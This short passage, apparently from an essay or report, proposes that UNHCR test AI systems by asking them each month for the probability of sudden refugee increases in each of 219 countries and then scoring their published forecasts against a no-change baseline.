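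UNHCR could run a similar test on displacement. Each month, it could ask several current AI systems for the probability of a sudden increase in refugees from each of its 219 countries, and publish the answers with their dates. If about 3% of cases are sudden increases, as in its existing model, there would be nearly 80 in a year, enough to score them separately and to compare the AI systems with a no-change baseline.
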